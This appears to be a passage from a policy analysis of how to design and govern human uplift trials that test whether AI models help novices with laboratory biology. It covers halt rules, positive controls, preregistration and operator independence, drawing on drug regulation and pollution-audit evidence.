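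The control arm should also have all the help that the target user could get without AI. The Active Site trial barred both arms from posting on forums and blocked email and messaging, but a real novice could have asked strangers for advice. If that advice would have helped the control arm more than the AI arm, the trial overestimated the uplift.

A developer would still choose the bottom of each permitted range, and a rival would choose the top. For participant training, requiring people to pass a test of AI use narrows the range better than requiring a number of hours, because the test measures what they have learned. For example, participants might have to score at least 80 per cent of what the AI system scores alone on a set of harmless practice questions, though someone must still choose the threshold and the questions. If the remaining range is wide, the trial could have one AI arm at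 the minimum and another at the maximum, and the halt rule would have to specify which arm's result to use.

### Ruling out an uplift of a stated size

A trial that finds no uplift may still have data compatible with a large one. In the Active Site trial, Hong and colleagues reported that the success rate in the AI arm was 0.79 times that in the control arm, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The trial therefore excluded a threefold increase in the success rate but not a twofold one. Active Site's own summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, appropriately concludes only that the result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect".

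How reassuring a finding of no uplift is depends on how much uplift would be dangerous. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future trial with a doubled likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The Active Site trial clearly excluded a fivefold uplift from mid-2025 models. A twofold uplift would presumably worry the forecasters less, but their answer doesn't show how much less.

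The choice between ratios and percentage points matters even more for a finding of no uplift than for an ordinary result. In percentage points, the upper end of the Active Site interval was 6.9, so the trial excluded the 15-point uplift in the invented halt rule. It could do so because the task was so hard that only 6.6 per cent of the control arm finished the core tasks. Even if AI had tripled that rate, the uplift would have been 13 points. A developer could exclude a 15-point uplift for almost any model by choosing a task that hardly anyone can finish.

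Drafters could prevent this by requiring a minimum success rate in the control arm, or by requiring the trial to rule out a given ratio between the two arms' success rates. The second option is expensive when the task is very hard. Suppose AI makes no difference and an authority wants an 80 per cent chance that the 95 per cent interval will exclude a doubling of the success rate. If 6.6 per cent of people succeed without AI, the trial needs about 460 people in each arm, which would cost roughly $11 million at Active Site's cost per participant. If 25 per cent succeed, about 100 people in each arm are enough.

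Developers lose the incentive to run small trials if they must rule out uplift before training can continue. The next table shows the chance that training continues under two halt rules. Under the first, training stops only if a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level finds uplift. Under the second, training continues only if the upper one-sided 95 per cent confidence limit for uplift is below 15 percentage points. The figures use the normal approximation and assume that 15 per cent of people succeed without AI.

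| People in each arm | Uplift of 10 points, must find uplift to halt | Uplift of 10 points, must exclude 15 points to continue | No uplift, must exclude 15 points to continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 78% | 12% | 44% |
| 100 | 45% | 23% | 91% |
| 400 | 3% | 55% | Nearly 100% |

A developer whose model gives 10 points of uplift would want the smallest possible trial if the authority had to find uplift, but the largest possible trial if the developer had to rule out 15 points of uplift. Under the second rule, however, a harmless model would fail more than half the time in a trial with 25 people in each arm, so a developer that could not afford a larger trial might have to stop training needlessly.

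Weak elicitation still pays under the exclusion rule, because it lowers the whole estimate instead of adding noise around it. In the earlier dilution example, AI raised success from 15 to 40 per cent for people who learned to use it. If only some of the AI arm learn, these are the chances that the trial would wrongly exclude an uplift of 15 points for the target user:

| Share of the AI arm that benefits | Average uplift in the trial | 75 people in each arm | 400 people in each arm |
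|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 25 points | 0.1% | Almost zero |
| Half | 12.5 points | 10% | 22% |
| A quarter | 6.25 points | 40% | 94% |

A larger trial makes this mistake more likely. If a trial had 400 people in each arm and three-quarters of the AI arm never learned to use the model, it would measure the wrong thing precisely, and the result would be very convincing. An exclusion rule therefore also needs the elicitation minimum and a way to check that participants reached it.

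### How drug regulators judge a finding of no difference

Drug companies usually have to show that a new drug works better than something else, but sometimes a company gains from finding no difference. If an effective drug already exists, giving patients a placebo may be unethical, so the company tries to show that the new drug is not much worse than the old one. Regulators call this a non-inferiority trial. If patients forget their pills or doctors measure symptoms carelessly, both drugs will look alike, and the company may win approval for a drug that does nothing.

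The main international guideline on the problem is ICH E10, which regulators in the European Union, Japan and the United States adopted. The FDA published the American version as *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001). The guideline defines assay sensitivity as a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. A trial's result proves that it had this ability only if the trial found a difference.

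Regulators therefore look for evidence from outside the trial. Similar trials in the past must have regularly shown that the old drug beats a placebo, and the new trial must resemble them in its patients, treatments and outcomes. The company must also set a margin in advance, and the trial must rule out that the new drug is worse than the old one by that margin or more. Suppose past trials show that the old drug reliably helps at least 10 more patients in 100 than a placebo does. If the new drug might be 10 points worse than the old one, it might be no better than a placebo, so the margin can't exceed 10 points. In practice it is usually smaller, because doctors want the new drug to keep a good part of the old one's benefit.

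The method does not work for some illnesses. Effective antidepressants often fail to beat a placebo even in well-run trials, so a finding that two antidepressants did equally well proves little. Many infections are easier to study this way, because far more patients recover with an effective drug than without one.

The guideline also covers trials in which a company compares its drug with a placebo to show that the drug does not cause some harm. Under the FDA guidance, it is then critical to ask whether the trial could have detected the harm if it existed. An uplift trial has the same logic, with AI access in place of the drug and dangerous skill in place of the harm.

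Past uplift trials do not yet give a regulator enough evidence that such trials can detect uplift when it exists. Very few have been run in real laboratories, and they have not consistently shown that novices with effective help do better at this kind of work. If METR's proposal for large trials every six months went ahead, a useful record might build up in a few years, though each new model and task would make the older trials less comparable. For now, researchers would have to show within each trial that it could have detected uplift.

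### Adding a positive control

A trial can show that it was able to detect useful help by including a positive control, an extra group that receives help already known to work. If this group does no better than the control arm, the trial could not have detected useful help from any source, and its null result should not count. According to the FDA guidance, a drug trial can often use both a placebo and an established drug. Using positive controls in uplift trials is an inference from drug regulation, not an established proposal. The EU Code's rules on model evaluations do not require a positive control, and neither the Los Alamos pilot nor the Active Site trial had one.

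A third group working from good written instructions would have made the Active Site result much easier to interpret. If 40 per cent of that group had finished the core tasks, the 5 per cent in the AI arm would suggest that the models gave poor help. If only 5 per cent had finished, eight weeks was probably too short for any novice, and the result would be weak evidence about AI.

A positive control that used written instructions would test whether the task was possible in the time available, but not whether participants knew how to use a chatbot. A developer could therefore train participants in the AI arm poorly and still pass. A better positive control would deliver help the same way the AI system does, for example by having human experts answer questions in an identical chat window. Participants who ask vague questions or forget to send photographs would then get less help from the experts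 too, and a failed positive control could reveal the poor training. But experts might ask for missing details where a model would guess, so even this control could miss some under-elicitation.

The cost of adding a group with expert help depends on how effective the help is. Suppose 15 per cent of a 75-person control arm succeed, and expert help raises the success rate to 60 per cent. A group of 25 people with that help would then show a significant benefit more than 99 per cent of the time. At Active Site's cost per participant, those 25 people would add about $310,000. If each expert could assist ten people at once, the experts would need about 390 hours in total for a trial as long as Active Site's, or $39,000 at $100 an hour.

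But a positive control that raises success by 45 points is a poor test for a rule with a threshold of 15 points. A badly run trial might detect the experts' help and still miss a smaller uplift that should stop training. The positive control should therefore raise success by about as much as the threshold. Drug regulators tie the margin to the smallest reliable effect of the old drug for a similar reason. With 75 people in each group, a real benefit of 15 points would be significant only 71 per cent of the time, so the authority would reject nearly three in ten sound trials. With 150 in each group, it would be significant 93 per cent of the time.

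Sponsors could bias this group as well. A developer might hire outstanding experts to make the trial look sensitive. A rival that expected a low result could arrange for unhelpful experts, so that the positive control failed and the authority had to discard the trial. A discarded trial would benefit the rival if training had to pause until someone ran a valid one, but it would benefit the developer if training could continue in the meantime. An authority could reduce both problems by choosing the experts itself and testing their help in a pilot.

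### Reading the transcripts

Records of what participants asked and what the model answered can show why a trial found no uplift. In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and RAND published an audit of such records from the Active Site trial. The audit, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), focused on the DNA assembly task, in which participants had to choose materials and a method before starting the laboratory work.

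Of the 77 people in the AI arm, 60 requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as choosing correctly. Only 12 completed the task, which made a lack of manual skill look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had ordered several items, with the correct ones among them, and their notebooks showed that they then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues reclassified everyone by what they had used in their final attempt:

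| Outcome for the 60 people who requested materials | Original coding | Reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong materials | 4 | 27 |
| Right materials, wrong method | Not counted | 4 |
| Workable choices, but failed in the laboratory | 44 | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |

Of the original 56 people, 21 per cent succeeded. Among the 29 who chose a workable combination and method, 41 per cent did. The audit treats 41 per cent as an upper limit, since people who chose wrongly might also have failed in the laboratory. Even so, more of the 56 failed because of bad choices than because of laboratory work.

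The transcripts confirmed that models had often given incorrect advice. Joe Torres, one of the trial's organisers, told Hindustan Times that the models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Participants seem to have noticed. Hong and colleagues found that between the second and eighth weeks, people in the AI arm became less convinced that AI was helping them, while people in the control arm became more convinced that it would have helped. Lack of use is unlikely to fully explain the trial's result, because the AI arm sent an average of 23 prompts a day.

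Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the serious mistakes that the 2025 models made, and that they cope much better with badly written prompts. A future trial could therefore find more uplift, even among novices with no better training. By a rough calculation, if all 60 people had made workable choices and 41 per cent of them had succeeded, the success rate across the AI arm would have been about 32 per cent, compared with 18 per cent in the control arm. The uplift would then have been 14 points instead of minus 2. This estimate for one task is generous, because it assumes that everyone was equally capable in the laboratory, but it is only one point below the threshold in the invented rule.

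A finding of no uplift applies only to the model that the participants used, and an authority should not extend it to a successor without new evidence. The authority could at least ask the successor the same questions that participants asked the earlier model and check whether the answers have improved. This would take days instead of months, but it can't show what participants would have done with better answers.

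Audits have their own weaknesses. One coding decision, to judge participants by what they used rather than what they ordered, moved 27 of the 56 out of the workable group. This decision seems right, but a rival with access to the transcripts could try other coding decisions until a low result appeared unreliable, and a developer could do the same with a high result. The recoded figures also cover only the AI arm, so they do not give a corrected uplift. Fair auditors would file their coding rules before the trial and apply them to both arms without knowing who had succeeded.

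### How strong the statistical evidence should be

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* proposes a significance level of 0.005 for new causal claims, rather than the usual 0.05. If AI makes no difference, this threshold will produce a false positive in one trial in 200 instead of one in 20. This caution makes sense in research, where scientists may build on a false finding for years. It also has some appeal in a rule for halting training, because an authority that tested many harmless models at 0.05 would eventually stop one by chance.

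But the stricter level would lower the chance of detecting uplift in the dilution example, here with 75 people in each arm and a one-sided test:

| AI arm | Significance level 0.05 | Significance level 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone benefits | 97% | 81% |
| Half benefit | 59% | 24% |

If elicitation is good, the stricter significance level causes a fairly small loss of statistical power, which a trial with about 120 people in each arm would recover. If half the AI arm gets no benefit, the test misses the uplift three times in four, and restoring the original 59 per cent chance of detecting it would take nearly 170 people in each arm. A developer that wanted a null result could therefore combine weak user training with the stricter significance level, and cite published guidance to justify that level.

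A significance level of 0.005 has the opposite effect if the developer has to rule out a dangerous uplift, because it makes it harder to establish that the model is safe enough. Suppose a model gives no uplift and 15 per cent of people succeed in each arm. With 75 people in each arm, the trial would rule out a 15-point uplift 82 per cent of the time at the 0.05 level, but only 50 per cent of the time at 0.005. A developer could therefore give equally scientific-sounding arguments for the strict level under one halt rule and against it under another.

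The right level depends on the halt rule. If an unnecessary halt lasts a few weeks and a missed danger could kill many people, the authority should accept more false alarms than a scientific journal would. A rule that stopped training indefinitely would need stronger evidence. The authority could get that evidence from a larger trial without accepting more missed dangers.

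## What does preregistration prevent, and what does it leave open?

A halt rule with a sensible threshold can still fail if the sponsor chooses the outcome, the participants or the statistical test after seeing the data. Preregistration prevents this because anyone can compare the published results with the dated plan. It does much less to stop a sponsor from choosing a weak design before filing.

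### What researchers file, and which choices it blocks

Before the first participant starts, the researchers file a protocol with a registry. It specifies who may take part, what each arm receives, what counts as success and how many people the trial needs. They can file the detailed analysis plan then or later, but must do so before unblinding, when the analysts learn which participants were in which arm. After the trial, they report the planned analyses and list every departure from the plan. The registry only stores the dated files, so someone else must check the report against them.

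| Later choice | What the registration fixes | What a sponsor can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Switching outcomes | One main outcome and its exact pass mark | Register an outcome that hardly anyone can reach |
| Dropping participants | Who counts in the analysis, including people who leave | Count leavers as failures and do little to keep people attending |
| Stopping early | The sample size and the dates of any early analyses | Register a trial that is too small or too short |
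| Changing the test | The test, its significance level and its direction | Register an unusually strict test |

Control over when to stop the trial is especially useful to a sponsor who wants a particular result. In the earlier example, where the true uplift is 18 points and each arm has 100 people, the 15-point rule halts training about 69 per cent of the time. If the developer could look at the results after every 25 people per arm and end the trial at the first estimate below 15 points, the chance of a halt would fall to about 42 per cent. A rival could instead end the trial at the first statistically significant uplift. If AI gave no uplift, a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level, repeated at the same four stages, would produce a false positive about 12 per cent of the time.

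### Evidence from medicine, psychology and economics

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with two of the 25 published later. All the later teams had registered their trials before publication, and none of the earlier teams had.

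Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. If those teams could have chosen their main outcome afterwards, close to half of the later trials might have reported success, not far from the earlier rate.

Around 2000, ordinary heart care also improved, which left new treatments less to add, and the institute became more closely involved in running the trials. Kaplan and Irvin found little change in how often trials used a placebo, so tougher comparisons probably don't explain the drop. They do not claim that registration caused the drop, and they could hardly show that with their data, because every later trial was registered and no earlier one was. Eighteen of the 25 later trials first received funding before the registry opened in 2000, so those teams registered projects that were already under way.

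Psychology has a stricter form of registration called the registered report, in which reviewers assess the design and the journal decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results. Scheel and colleagues (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports with a random sample of 152 ordinary articles. The first hypothesis was supported in 96 per cent of the ordinary articles but only 44 per cent of the registered reports. They consider less selective publication and fewer false positives a plausible explanation. Researchers may also choose the format to test ideas they doubt or repeat findings they distrust, which would also lower the rate. O'Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, noted that there was still relatively little evidence that the format reduces bias, and set out to build a database pairing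 registered reports with closely matched ordinary articles.

Registration achieves little if nobody checks the published results against it. *COMPare* (Goldacre et al., 2019) compared 67 trials in five leading medical journals with their registered or published plans. On average, the trials correctly reported 76 per cent of their planned main outcomes and 55 per cent of their secondary ones, and each added about five outcomes without saying they were new. The team sent the journals 58 letters of correction, and they published 23. A reader who sees only the article cannot tell which mismatches are innocent. Some may be, since registry entries can be vague or out of date and researchers sometimes change an outcome for good reasons.

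The plan's level of detail also seems to matter. Brodeur and colleagues (2024), in *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, collected 15,992 test results from randomised trials in 15 economics journals. Registration alone made no meaningful difference to signs of p-hacking (trying analyses until one is significant). Trials with a complete analysis plan showed significantly fewer signs of it, although careful researchers may simply be more likely to write complete plans. Even researchers who write a complete plan cannot foresee everything, and *"Post" Pre-Analysis Plans* (2025) develops ways to draw valid conclusions from unregistered analyses.

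The researchers in these studies mostly hoped to find an effect, as did the drug makers in the preregistered trials Oostrom studied, where the sponsorship effect nearly vanished. Registration should likewise restrain a rival looking for high uplift well. A developer that fears a halt would be happy with a null result, and 22 of the 25 registered heart trials produced one without anyone needing to break the rules.

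### How Active Site's registration would look to a suspicious rival

The Active Site trial was more open than most. Suppose a rival suspects that the organisers wanted a low result. This is what each step in the registration would do to answer the suspicion:

| Step | When | Would it satisfy the rival? |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol registered | Before participants started | Yes, for the main outcome |
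| Random assignment from a public source | Times registered in advance | Yes |
| Analysis plan registered | After the start, before unblinding | Only if the rival trusts the blinding |
| Success criteria amended | During and after the trial | Partly |
| Expert forecasts collected | After the trial had started | No, because they came too late to change the design |

The random assignment is the easiest step to verify. America's standards institute, NIST, runs a beacon that publishes random numbers at regular intervals. Active Site registered in advance the publication times of the numbers it would use, and an independent statistician fed those numbers into a program that is now public. Because nobody could have known the numbers beforehand, nobody could have picked a favourable split. For a complete check, the team would also need a dated copy of the participant list, since reordering the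 names afterwards would change the group assignments.

The analysis plan requires more trust. Hong and colleagues say they replaced the z-test because too few people had succeeded for it to be reliable. Staff can see a low overall success rate without knowing who had AI, so the change is consistent with proper blinding. But the cell culture result fell short of significance under the new test. A rival would have to take the team's word that nobody who made the decision knew which participants had AI. Two coordinators did know, but they had no part in the design, outcome assessment or analysis.

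The team changed its success criteria several times. On the second day, it relaxed the standard for moving on from the pipetting exercise because few people were passing. Before any DNA samples arrived, it lowered the amount needed for partial success at DNA assembly. After the trial ended but before unblinding, it cut the quantity needed for success at virus production to a fifth. The team said it made this last change because participants had received only small amounts of material and the new figure matched what staff could achieve.

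On a task this hard, lowering the pass mark can make a difference between the arms easier to detect, so this amendment should worry a developer more than a rival. But under a binding rule, either side could object to a pass mark set after the last sample. Publishing the results under both the old and new marks would settle most of the dispute.

### What a plan achieves when interests conflict

Kasy and Spiess (2024) argue in *Optimal Pre-analysis Plans* that a plan is useful when a researcher and a decision-maker have different interests and the researcher has private information. A researcher working alone has no reason to cheat, and one who wants the same thing as the decision-maker can report whatever matters after seeing the data, so neither needs a plan.

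In their model, an analyst such as a drug company may send the decision-maker a plan, then sees a set of results and chooses which to report. The analyst always wants the decision-maker to reject the hypothesis being tested. The analyst cannot falsify a result but can hide one, because the decision-maker can't tell a hidden result from an experiment that was never run.

A developer is in this position if training may continue only once a trial has ruled out an uplift of 15 points. The hypothesis it wants rejected is that the model is dangerous. Suppose up to ten laboratories run the same trial, and the authority does not know how many will finish. Carried over to this case, Kasy and Spiess's example with ten possible results gives the following chances of clearing a model whose true uplift is exactly 15 points:

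| What the authority does | Chance of wrongly clearing the model | Effect on a harmless model |
|---|---|---|
| Pools whatever results the developer reports | Close to 50% | Clears it easily |
| Demands all ten results | Below 5% | Almost never clears it |
| Chooses in advance which laboratories count | Below 5% | Clears it sometimes |
| Lets the developer name the laboratories in advance, then demands all of those | 5% | Clears it much more often |

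The last option does best because the developer knows which laboratories are likely to finish, and registration lets the authority use that knowledge without trusting the developer. The authority must then assume the worst about any promised result that is missing. If the authority instead had to find uplift before it could halt training, a developer could avoid a halt by reporting nothing, so a missing result would have to count as evidence of uplift. This reversal is an inference from the model, in which the analyst always wants a rejection.

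An authority could also publish a list of acceptable plans and let the developer choose one before the trial. Kasy and Spiess show that any decision rule that can work despite the analyst's incentives can be implemented this way. The authority has to keep bad plans off the list, but in this model a plan can be bad only by misusing honest data. The example assumes that every laboratory's result varies around the true effect, but a developer that trains participants in the AI arm badly lowers the results at all ten laboratories, and complete reporting doesn't correct that.

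### Registering a weak design

A sponsor can preregister a trial that gives users one hour of training rather than forty. If it follows that plan exactly, it can truthfully say that it made every choice in advance. A null result from this trial may look more trustworthy than one from a better-designed trial with several honest amendments.

Some of the most important choices may not appear in the plan. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns of "hidden degrees of freedom" in model specifications, prompts and data processing, and says that reports often omit model versions, interface design and departures from the plan. A plan that specifies only "access to a frontier model" lets the sponsor choose the model version, prompts and interface later.

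Trial shopping takes advantage of the freedom that exists before filing. A developer runs several private pilots, each with a different design, and registers the most convenient one. Suppose it has five designs that it could defend in public. The uplift each would find on average varies around 18 points, with a standard deviation of 5. The developer registers the design with the lowest pilot result and runs it properly, with 100 new people in each arm:

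| How the developer chooses | Average uplift the chosen design would find | Chance of a halt under the 15-point rule |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 18 points | 65% |
| Lowest of five pilots with 25 people per arm | 15.8 points | 54% |
| Lowest of five pilots with 100 people per arm | 14.3 points | 46% |

Because the final trial uses new participants, the real weakness of the chosen design carries over from the pilots but the luck does not. At Active Site's cost per participant, the smaller pilots together would cost about $3.1 million. If a halt would cost the developer $500 million, reducing the chance of a halt by 11 percentage points is worth $55 million.

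### Making trial shopping harder

Banning pilots would be a mistake. Hong and colleagues misjudged the success rates in their own study and concluded that future studies may need larger pilots. An authority could instead require sponsors to register every pilot before it starts and attach the results to the main registration. A sponsor could still run a secret pilot, especially with employees as participants, but it would leave evidence in the form of payments, messages and records of access to a model that has no safeguards. If an unregistered pilot came to light, the authority could reject the trial and keep training paused until somebody had run a new trial.

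If outside reviewers assessed the design before data collection, as journals do with registered reports, they could reject an impossible task or a token training course. The authority would also have to promise in advance to accept the result of an approved design. Otherwise, whichever side lost could dispute the task again after seeing the result.

Forecasts can help reviewers notice a trial that could never trigger a halt. Active Site approached the Forecasting Research Institute in August 2025, when the trial was already running. The institute asked 77 people, including 30 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, how many participants would complete all three core tasks. These are the median answers:

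| Group | Control arm | AI arm | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% | 10 points |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 15 points |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 8 points |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points |

The forecasts for the control arm are the most useful for judging the design, because they don't depend on how good the model is. If 8 per cent of the control arm succeeded, as the superforecasters predicted, AI would have had to almost triple the success rate to add 15 points. Reviewers who had seen that forecast before the trial could have asked for an easier task or more time. The virologists' forecast would have misled them, though the groups of forecasters were small and the differences between them uncertain.

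After learning the result, the forecasters expected 7 per cent of the AI arm to succeed in a 2026 repeat of the trial and 11 per cent in a 2030 repeat. If each arm had 75 people and the control arm's success rate stayed at 6.6 per cent, the 15-point rule would almost never halt training in 2026 and would halt it about 1 per cent of the time in 2030. The forecasters may have expected modest help from AI, but the rule would also be unlikely to halt training on this task if they underestimated the AI arm's success.

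Preregistered predictions stop people from claiming afterwards that they had expected the result, and one of the researchers behind the trial, writing on METR's website, calls them a very useful reference point. They are less reliable when the forecaster has a stake in the outcome. *Contracting for Decision-Relevant Beliefs* (2026) considers a decision-maker who cannot tell what an expert wants. In that setting, if experts with different wishes could each hold any belief, no rule based only on their stated beliefs can both respond to those beliefs and keep the experts honest. An authority should therefore recruit forecasters with nothing to gain from a halt, pay them for accuracy, and treat a worrying forecast as a reason to examine the trial's design.

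Some details, such as the exact task, may be too hazardous to publish. The sponsor can put them in a sealed file and publish only its hash, a short string of characters calculated from the contents. Changing even one letter in the file would change the hash, so inspectors with security clearance can later confirm that they are reading the original. But a sponsor could publish hashes of several different files and later open whichever one suited it. The authority should accept only one numbered filing per trial and keep its own copy of the sealed file from the start.

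### A sample registration

A registration for a halt rule has to cover the decision as well as the analysis. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) proposes a "normative pre-analysis plan" that sets the decision rule before data collection and lists the policies under consideration and what the decision-maker is trying to maximise. An authority could use such a plan to state how many needless halts it would accept to avoid missing one danger.

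The hypothetical trial below assumes that 20 per cent of people succeed without AI. If the model adds 5 percentage points, the trial rules out a 15-point uplift about 90 per cent of the time. If the model adds 15 points, the trial wrongly rules out that uplift about 5 per cent of the time. At Active Site's cost per participant, the trial would cost about $9.3 million.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Filing | Number 1 for Developer A's next training run, filed on 1 March 2027, before recruitment |
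| Decision | Training continues only if the trial is valid and the upper one-sided 95 per cent confidence limit for uplift is below 15 percentage points. Otherwise it stops until a later trial meets this standard |
| Reason for the standard | The authority accepts a needless halt in one case in ten, at 5 points of uplift, to keep the risk of missing a 15-point uplift at one in twenty |
| Target user | One person working alone, with some university science, no laboratory experience, regular practice with AI and 160 hours to spend |
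| Model version | The most capable version on 1 April 2027, with its hash on file and no updates during the trial |
| Refusals | Developer A removes them, and the operator tests this with filed questions before the first session |
| Prompts and tools | Filed prompt guide, web search, image upload, file analysis and two named specialist programs |
| User training | Up to 40 hours for everyone before random assignment. Only people who score at least 80 per cent of the AI system's own score on filed practice questions enter the trial |
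| Hours and pay | Forty sessions of four hours, at $30 an hour, plus $2,000 for success in any group |
| Control arm | Internet access, including permission to ask questions on forums, but no AI tools |
| Positive control | Experts chosen by the authority answer questions through the same chat window as the AI system. In a registered pilot, their help added about 15 points |
| Task | A harmless laboratory exercise, described in a sealed file that the authority also holds |
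| Main outcome | Completion by the last session, judged by staff who do not know the arms, with the pass mark in the sealed file |
| Participants | 300 in the AI arm, 300 in the control arm and 150 in the positive control |
| Random assignment | The NIST beacon's number at noon UTC on 3 May 2027, applied to an ordered list of participants filed the day before |
| Who counts | Everyone assigned, with leavers counted as failures |
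| Validity | The positive control must beat the control arm in a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level, and no more than 10 per cent of any group may leave |
| Elicitation check | At least 80 per cent of the AI arm must pass a second test of AI use halfway through, or a finding of low uplift does not count |
| Early stopping | Only for safety, with no early comparison of the arms |
| Analysis | Difference between the two success rates, with a confidence interval from the normal approximation and no adjustment for other variables |
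| Earlier pilots | Two, both registered, in which 18 and 22 per cent succeeded without AI. Full results attached |
| Forecasts | Thirty people with no stake in the result gave medians of 21 per cent for the control arm and 29 per cent for the AI arm |
| Departures from the plan | The operator records each one, with its date and reason, before unblinding and reports the result with and without the change. If the two versions lead to different decisions, the original plan applies |

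## Does an independent operator remove the problem?

The sample registration depends heavily on the operator, the organisation that recruits participants, runs the trial and records the outcomes. The operator's staff also check that the developer has removed the model's refusals, keep AI tools out of the control arm and log every departure from the plan. An operator with its own name and offices may still not be independent, because the developer may have chosen it, pay its bills, supply the model and decide what it can publish.

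### Five powers a sponsor can keep

| Power the sponsor keeps | How it could lower the measured uplift | Who could hold the power instead |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the operator | Hire the one whose usual methods find least | The authority, by lottery |
| Paying | Offer future contracts only after welcome results | A common fund that pays a fixed fee |
| Controlling model access | Supply a weaker version, or bring back refusals midway | An inspector with a frozen copy of the model |
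| Approving the protocol | Reject designs until one is weak enough | The authority |
| Controlling publication | Withhold or delay a high result | The operator, which reports straight to the authority |

A sponsor that keeps only one of these powers can still change the outcome. Suppose five honest operators would each use a slightly different design, so the uplift each would find on average differs, with a mean of 18 points and a standard deviation of 5. If the authority picks one at random and it tests 100 people in each arm, the 15-point rule halts training about 65 per cent of the time. If the developer knows the operators' habits and hires the one that tends to find the least uplift, the chance of a halt falls to about 34 per cent, even though that operator has done nothing wrong.

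A developer that controls access to the model can bias the trial even if the operator is neutral. Suppose the true uplift is 18 points, but a change on the developer's servers makes the model refuse some requests again, so that a quarter of the AI arm gets no benefit. The uplift in the trial falls to 13.5 points, and the chance of a halt falls from 69 per cent to about 40 per cent. The operator might not notice, because participants get many unhelpful answers anyway.

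A sponsor that controls publication doesn't need to interfere with the trial, because it can keep a high uplift result private. Even if the halt rule counts a failure to publish against the developer, the sponsor could still cut inconvenient caveats from a favourable report.

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, looked for such divisions of power in 12 African AI evaluation projects and in joint tests by national AI safety institutes. They distinguish authority over a test's design from control of its resources, such as computing power, funding and access to the model. Evaluators who designed a test but relied on others for resources never had more than partial independence. In a 2025 joint exercise led by Singapore and Britain, for example, Kenya's institute built new tasks on fraud and phishing, but there is no record of it running the models.

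The finding is partly a matter of definition, because the paper counts the ability to keep testing without a provider's approval as part of independence. The paper also doesn't measure how much the results would have changed. Still, it describes a pressure that would not appear in an operator's contract. Researchers who rely on a company's systems may avoid findings that could lead the company to withdraw their access later, even if nobody asks them to.

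### The Gujarat pollution audits

The best evidence that removing these powers changes what auditors report comes from Gujarat, India. Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

In a two-year experiment, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system. They took 473 plants and randomly moved about half of them to new rules, which made four changes:

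- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover proper measurements.
- A separate technical agency went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were closer to the repeat measurements.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, a harmful air pollutant. The true figure was 59 per cent, according to Duflo and colleagues. Many of the reported readings were just below the limit, as one would expect if the auditors knew what result their clients needed.

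The new rules made auditors about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully at the plants under the new rules. This suggests that the old system corrupted ordinary auditors rather than attracting unusually dishonest ones.

Plants also responded to the more honest reports by polluting less. Duflo and colleagues found that pollution fell by about 0.21 standard deviations on average among plants under the new rules, mostly at the dirtiest ones. The experiment cannot show how much each change contributed, because random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements all began together.

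### What an uplift trial could copy

| Change in Gujarat | Equivalent in an uplift trial | Does it need many operators? |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | The authority draws the operator by lottery | Yes |
| Central pool | Developers pay a levy, and the fund pays the operator | No |
| Repeat measurements | A second team rechecks samples, transcripts and the model | It needs at least one other team |
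| Accuracy bonus | Extra pay for records that pass these checks | No, but comparing whole trials would |

The central pool is the easiest to copy. METR suggests that AI companies could pool their contributions, or that government AI safety institutes could run the trials. A pool stops an operator from depending on one client, but if the companies run it together, they may all prefer a low result. The companies should therefore have to contribute, and they should have no say in who receives the money.

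Accuracy bonuses are much harder to copy in uplift trials because there is no true value to check against. In Gujarat, the technical agency could measure the same chimney again. An authority could repeat an uplift trial and pay a bonus if the results agreed, but the bonus would mostly reward luck. With 100 people in each arm, two identical, honestly run trials would differ by more than 10 points about a quarter of the time.

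Parts of a trial are easier to check than the whole. A second team could remeasure stored samples, send the filed test questions to the model again and recode a random selection of transcripts without knowing which participants had succeeded. These checks would catch invented outcomes or a change of model, but not poor user training, because the second team would be checking results from the same badly trained participants. Similarly, the repeat readings in Gujarat tested whether auditors had reported honestly, not whether someone had chosen the wrong thing to measure.

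The authority could also check whether results cluster just below the limit, as the readings in Gujarat did. If trial after trial found an uplift of 13 or 14 points under a 15-point rule, it would have good reason to investigate. But it would need dozens of results to see the pattern, and the Gujarat study had hundreds of plants.

Honest trials might also lead developers to reduce the danger, as honest audits led plants to reduce pollution. A developer that could no longer count on a favorable result might leave some hazardous biology out of the training data, which would lower the model's actual uplift.

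### What Active Site's funders could and could not control

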